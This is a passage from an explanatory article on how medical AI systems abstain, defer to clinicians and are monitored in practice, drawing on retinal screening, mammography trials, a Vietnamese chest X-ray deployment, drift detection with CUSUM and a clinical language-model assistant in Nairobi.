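| Colorectal tissue | 51% | 22% |
| Skin lesions, four known types | 85% | 68% |
| Skin diseases, 40 known types | 76% | 74% |
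| Breast tissue | 78% | 77% |

The third collection had 158 unfamiliar diseases, so a confirmed example of one may have been little help with the next. In a hospital, where new diseases may each appear only once or twice, the benefit could be similarly small.

Much of the benefit came from having diagnoses at all, however the images were chosen. When Ye and colleagues picked images at random and kept the rest of the method, the average false-pass rate was 62.5%, compared with 60.3% for careful selection, and random selection did better on colorectal tissue. They varied the amount of feedback on only one collection, where AUROC had nearly stopped improving by the time about 1% of images had feedback. A hospital might therefore get most of the gain from a small random sample, which would add little to the queue.

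The experiments used the collections' own labels in place of doctors, so the feedback was never late and always matched the recorded answer. A real doctor who mistook an unseen disease for a known one would place it in the familiar collection, making CHILD more likely to accept similar images. CHILD also mostly sends doctors images near the boundary, so an unfamiliar image that the detector scores as clearly familiar goes straight to the model without a doctor correcting the detector. Having doctors review a random sample as well would occasionally catch such an image.

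## What has happened in working clinics

Screening programmes for diabetic eye disease and breast cancer provide most of the evidence on how abstention works outside experiments. They have used AI on hundreds of thousands of people, and some have checked afterwards what the AI missed. There is less evidence on chest X-ray systems and language-model assistants.

### Eye photographs that the AI refuses

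Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. In many screening programmes, a nurse or technician photographs the eye and an AI system grades the damage. Before the AI grades the photograph, an image-quality check decides whether it is *gradable*, meaning clear enough to read. This check works like a narrow OOD detector that responds to blur and dark areas but is not designed to recognise unfamiliar diseases.

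*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied nurses using Google's system at 11 clinics in Thailand. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and results could take ten weeks. The system could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

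Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes how the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's records, and only patients who needed an appointment had to travel.

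Rejection rates vary widely between programmes. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample from a programme that had screened about 600,000 people with Google's system. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* covers a different AI at an Indian community health centre, and *Testing a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* covers a Spanish programme.

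| Programme | Rejected by the AI | Rejected by human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Large Indian programme | 20.9% of photographs | 13.1% |
| Indian community health centre | 4 of 686 eyes | 50 of 686 eyes |
| Spanish programme | 1.0% of photographs | not reported |

A low rejection rate can mean that the photographs are good or that the check misses unreadable ones. At the Indian health centre, the check caught only four of the 50 eyes that graders considered unreadable. Cataracts, which cloud the lens, were present in 21 of the 50, and the AI rejected none of these. In the large programme, the check was stricter than the specialists. Brant and colleagues explain that its threshold was meant to protect grading accuracy and that each institution could in principle choose its own.

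A check can also accept unreadable photographs and reject readable ones. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested one on 20,489 eyes that field workers in India had photographed with handheld cameras on house-to-house visits. It accepted about a third of the unreadable photographs, and about four in ten of the photographs it rejected were readable.

In the large Indian programme, the AI rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people, possibly because older people more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that do not open fully. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports on 799 patients in an American programme who had unreadable images and then a full eye examination within a year. About 3% had severe or more advanced retinopathy and 2.9% had swelling at the centre of the retina, so most referrals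 for an unreadable image found nothing urgent. The rate of sight-threatening disease was not substantially higher than among other patients.

Published accuracy figures often leave out patients whose images were unreadable. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 30 studies had excluded such images from their results. If one of these studies reports 95% sensitivity, a clinic cannot tell from that figure how many patients received no answer.

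### Errors in the photographs that pass

At nine Thai sites, retina specialists reviewed every photograph to check the AI's answers. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) compared the AI and these specialists with a reference standard set by a panel of specialists. The AI detected 91.4% of the vision-threatening cases and the reviewing specialists 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Even though the reviewers detected fewer cases, they and the AI may together catch more than either does alone.

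The large Indian programme checked a random sample about once a quarter. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and the final set contained 4,537 on which all three agreed. Among the readable photographs, the AI graded four of the most serious cases as only moderate. Because moderate disease also leads to a referral, all 146 patients with severe or more advanced retinopathy would still have seen a specialist.

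Brant and colleagues report this as a miss rate of 0%, but with 146 cases the true rate could still be about 2%. For the broader group with any sight-threatening disease, including swelling at the centre of the retina, the AI failed to refer 3.7%. If the sample is typical, that is roughly 2,000 of the 600,000 people screened. The real number may be lower, because the sample included only one eye per patient and a problem in the other eye would also have led to a referral. Leaving out photographs the graders disagreed on probably made the AI look better, since those are likely to be the hard ones.

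### Mammograms sorted by confidence

In breast screening, the AI can handle the cases at both ends of its confidence range and leave the middle to people. A retrospective study by Leibig and colleagues (2022) found that this division of labour did better than either the AI or radiologists alone. The German PRAIM study then tested a version of it in routine screening (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, and at least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them.

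The software applies two thresholds. It tags the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepares an alert called the *safety net*. If the radiologist reads one of these scans and finds nothing suspicious, the alert appears, marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The software gives no advice on the remaining scans, about 40%. Two radiologists still read every scan, including those tagged normal, so the AI's abstention does not change who reads the scan.

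The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists rejected just over half of them and accepted 1,077. They also overruled the normal tag on 8,032 scans by sending them to a meeting of several radiologists. Both corrections found cancers, but at very different cost:

| | Radiologist accepted the AI's alert | Radiologists questioned a normal tag |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled for tests | 541 | 1,905 |
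| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

About one in three recalls prompted by the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 95 recalls made by overruling the normal tag. Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts. That may be slightly too strong, because an alert appears when one radiologist finds nothing, and the other might have noticed the tumour. But most of the 204 would probably have been missed, since the AI group's detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.7 in the comparison group, after statistical adjustment. Recall rates were about the same in both groups.

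Detecting more cancers has drawbacks as well as benefits. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue and might never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women.

The normal tag may also have made radiologists less careful. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal and 30 seconds for scans with no tag. Among scans that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the comparison group, where the tag was not displayed when they reported the scan. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the comparison is based on only 45 cancers, and radiologists chose when to use the AI.

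That choice caused a serious problem for the study. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged scans in the AI software, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious scans. The AI group therefore contained too many easy cases, and the researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that corrected for this. It also meant that some radiologists were reading suspicious scans, which the safety net was designed for, in software that couldn't show its alerts.

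The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this bias by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, whereas standard practice is two readers for every scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later results, in which detection was 29% higher with AI and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

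Those results also include *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one. The rate was 12% lower with AI. The trial was designed to show that the AI arm was no worse, and the difference is not significant evidence that it was better. Even so, this is the most reassuring result from any of these programmes, because it counts cancers that screening missed.

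### Scans that never reach the AI

Every programme also has cases that the AI does not read. The GEMINI study in Aberdeen, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, started with about 17,150 eligible women. The AI's exclusion criteria ruled out 10.4% of the examinations it received. A software fault excluded a larger group. Images from 29.1% of the women were never sent to the AI because old code ended the session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The AI therefore read fewer than two thirds of the eligible cases.

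The fault did no obvious harm, since radiologists were reading all the scans anyway. Cancer detection and recall rates were almost identical for women whose images were sent and those whose images were not. If the hospital had already cut its staff to match the AI's expected workload, nearly 5,000 extra scans would have needed readers.

### Defining a gray zone by target reliability

PRAIM's developers chose thresholds that would tag about 60% of scans as normal and trigger the safety net on 1.5%. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from the reliability that clinicians require. A hospital might demand that at least 99% of the women the AI clears are free of cancer, and that at least 95% of those it flags have cancer. Software then uses past cases to find a low score below which the first target is met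 and a high score above which the second is met. People read the scans in between, in the *gray zone*. A hospital can also set the zones by weighing the harm of errors against the burden of referrals, as in Chow's rule.

Kim and colleagues tested two commercial products on 1,000 mammograms, 40% of which showed cancer. The first product had the higher AUROC, 0.928 against 0.882. But when the researchers allowed no missed cancers, the second product cleared 290 women and the first only 167. A hospital that wanted its radiologists to read fewer easy cases might therefore prefer the product with the lower AUROC.

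This reversal is less secure than it looks. If the hospital allows no missed cancers, the threshold has to be below the lowest score given to any cancer, so a single unusual case can determine the size of the zone. The researchers also set the threshold on the same cases they used to test it, which guaranteed no misses among the 290 cleared women. Even if they had fixed the threshold beforehand, finding no misses among 290 women would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 1%.

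The targets also depend on how common cancer is. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in about six of every 1,000 women. A program that cleared every woman without analysing her scan would be right 99.4% of the time and meet a 99% target. Screening programmes need a much stricter target, or one based on the share of cancers missed. Among the scans that PRAIM's software tagged normal, 99.98% had no known cancer so far.

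### Missed fractures in a Vietnamese hospital

A chest X-ray system at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam made an error similar to the missed fracture in the earlier sections. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues connected the system to the hospital's image archive and compared its answers with radiologists' reports on 6,285 examinations from the last two months of 2020 (*Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, 2022). The system's F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal scans found with the share of alarms that are right, fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 in the hospital.

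The system missed about 550 of 1,756 abnormal scans and raised about 730 false alarms. Some of the fall in F1, perhaps nearly half, came from the mix of patients. Only 27.9% of the hospital's scans were abnormal, compared with 48.4% of the training data, and F1 tends to drop when abnormal scans are rarer. If 48.4% of the hospital's scans had been abnormal, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 0.74.

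Many of the missed scans showed broken ribs or collarbones. The model's training data included such fractures, but in only 0.46% of examples. The radiologists who wrote the hospital's reports also had clinical information that the model lacked, which may have helped them find fractures.

The system screened its inputs with two filters separate from the main model. The first used the file's labels to select chest X-rays. Side views and other body parts were sometimes mislabelled and got through, so a small network then checked that the image was a frontal view. A frontal X-ray with a broken rib passes both filters, as it should, and would probably pass a general OOD detector too.

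The model's own confidence might have helped catch the missed fractures. The system called a scan abnormal if its score was above 0.5 and normal otherwise, with no option to abstain. Having a person review scans that scored just below 0.5 would have caught the fractures if their scores were in that range, but not if they were close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the scores, so we can't tell which was the case.

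The radiologists found the fractures, because they reported on every scan as usual and the study did not affect patients' care. The AI's results were compared with their reports afterwards, which required a program to match files from two hospital systems and search the reports for standard phrases. Without that work, the hospital would not have known how often its AI was wrong.

### Alarms about a batch of scans

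A hospital can monitor its incoming scans for changes without knowing the right diagnoses. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues at the FDA and two universities adapted a method from factory quality control for this. They measured how similar each scan's features are to the average features of the training scans.

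One rule applies to single scans and flags any whose score is more than three standard deviations from the training average. Another, called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), looks for small changes that persist. If x is the day's average difference from the training scans, μ its normal value and σ its normal standard deviation, the running total is

new total = max(0, old total + x − μ − σ/2),

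and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 4σ. Suppose a new scanner raises the daily average by one standard deviation. No single day is unusual enough to break the three-standard-deviation rule, but the total grows by σ/2 a day and triggers the alarm on the ninth day.

Zamzmi and colleagues tested this in simulations with 100 images a day for 60 days. In one simulation, the share of CT slices taken from the wrong angle rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5% halfway through. CUSUM raised an alarm two days later. The three-standard-deviation rule, applied to daily averages, raised one on day 34 and few after that, although the change continued.

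A batch alarm does not identify which patients are affected. In another simulation, children's X-rays began to appear among adults'. CUSUM detected the change quickly but had given some false alarms beforehand. The rule for single scans caught 85% of the children's X-rays and wrongly flagged 15% of the adults'. On a day with four children among 100 patients, it would flag three or four of the children and about 14 adults. To protect individual children, staff would have to check all 18 or so flagged scans, but the batch alarm is enough if they only need to know that the referral pattern has changed.

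The batch alarm also comes too late for patients whose scans the AI has already read, and it does not identify the cause. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that the shift they detected could reflect the hospital or the imaging technique as much as the patients' ages. The alarm does not measure accuracy either, and a model may start to miss a rare disease without any visible change in the daily average.

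Another option is to monitor the AI's answers. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes the trial of Google's system at 12 British sites, where the AI processed 9,266 live cases without affecting anyone's care. Researchers tracked how many women it would have recalled and adjusted the threshold to suit each service. This can correct a threshold that flags too many or too few women overall, but it cannot show whether the AI is flagging the right ones.

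### A language-model assistant in Nairobi

Language models can check a clinician's decisions much as PRAIM's safety net does. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool called AI Consult. It checked clinicians' notes and decisions during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for the most serious concerns. The clinician made the final decision.

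The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Clinicians did not always act on the warnings. At first, more than a third of visits ended with a red signal still showing, and this fell to about a fifth after Penda encouraged staff to use the tool.

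A red signal that remains at the end of a visit can mean that the clinician ignored good advice or rightly rejected bad advice. The fall in red signals may mean that clinicians made better decisions, or that they learned to write notes that the software would not flag. The physicians' reviews are better evidence because they did not depend on the signal's colour. The physicians could also find errors in visits that the tool had marked green, but they worked from the notes and could not see what the clinician had failed to ask or record.

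### Errors that nobody follows up

Hospitals usually do further tests on the patients their AI flags, so false alarms come to light within weeks. They do little more with the patients it clears. A missed cancer may not appear for years, and the patient may by then be at another hospital. Counts of known errors therefore make the cleared cases look safer than they are.

In PRAIM, the 45 known cancers among normal-tagged scans are only those that radiologists found at the time. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to count the interval cancers. That follow-up should also show whether the radiologists were right to reject 1,156 safety-net alerts. The team also simulated a system in which nobody reads the normal-tagged scans. In the simulation, reading fell by 57% and detection was still 16.7% above the comparison group, but these results cannot include cancers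 that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

In a separate British study of Google's system, panels drawn from 22 readers settled disagreements between the AI and a human reader, using old mammograms from women whose health was known for the next 39 months. Xi and Golden report that the panels overruled the AI's warnings about 93 women who did have cancer. Most of these cancers were hard to spot, and doctors had diagnosed them between screenings or at the next one. Without the follow-up, each warning would have looked like a false alarm that the panel had sensibly dismissed.

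Follow-up does not settle who was at fault, because some interval cancers were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists found visible signs in 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 cases, an AI marked the correct site in 35% and a wrong one in 24%. A program that gave only a single suspicion score for the whole scan would have received credit for both groups.

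Better performance on the cancers radiologists find may not carry over to the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the AI used in MASAI on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 55%.

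Re-reading a random sample of accepted cases gives faster results, but it only works when errors are fairly common. The Indian eye programme could learn a lot from 4,537 photographs because about one in ten readable ones showed sight-threatening disease. In PRAIM, radiologists found fewer than two cancers per 10,000 scans tagged as normal. A hospital that re-read 1,000 such scans would most likely find none, which would not rule out a rate of 30 per 10,000. To measure rare misses, a screening programme has to link its AI's records to a cancer registry and wait for later diagnoses.
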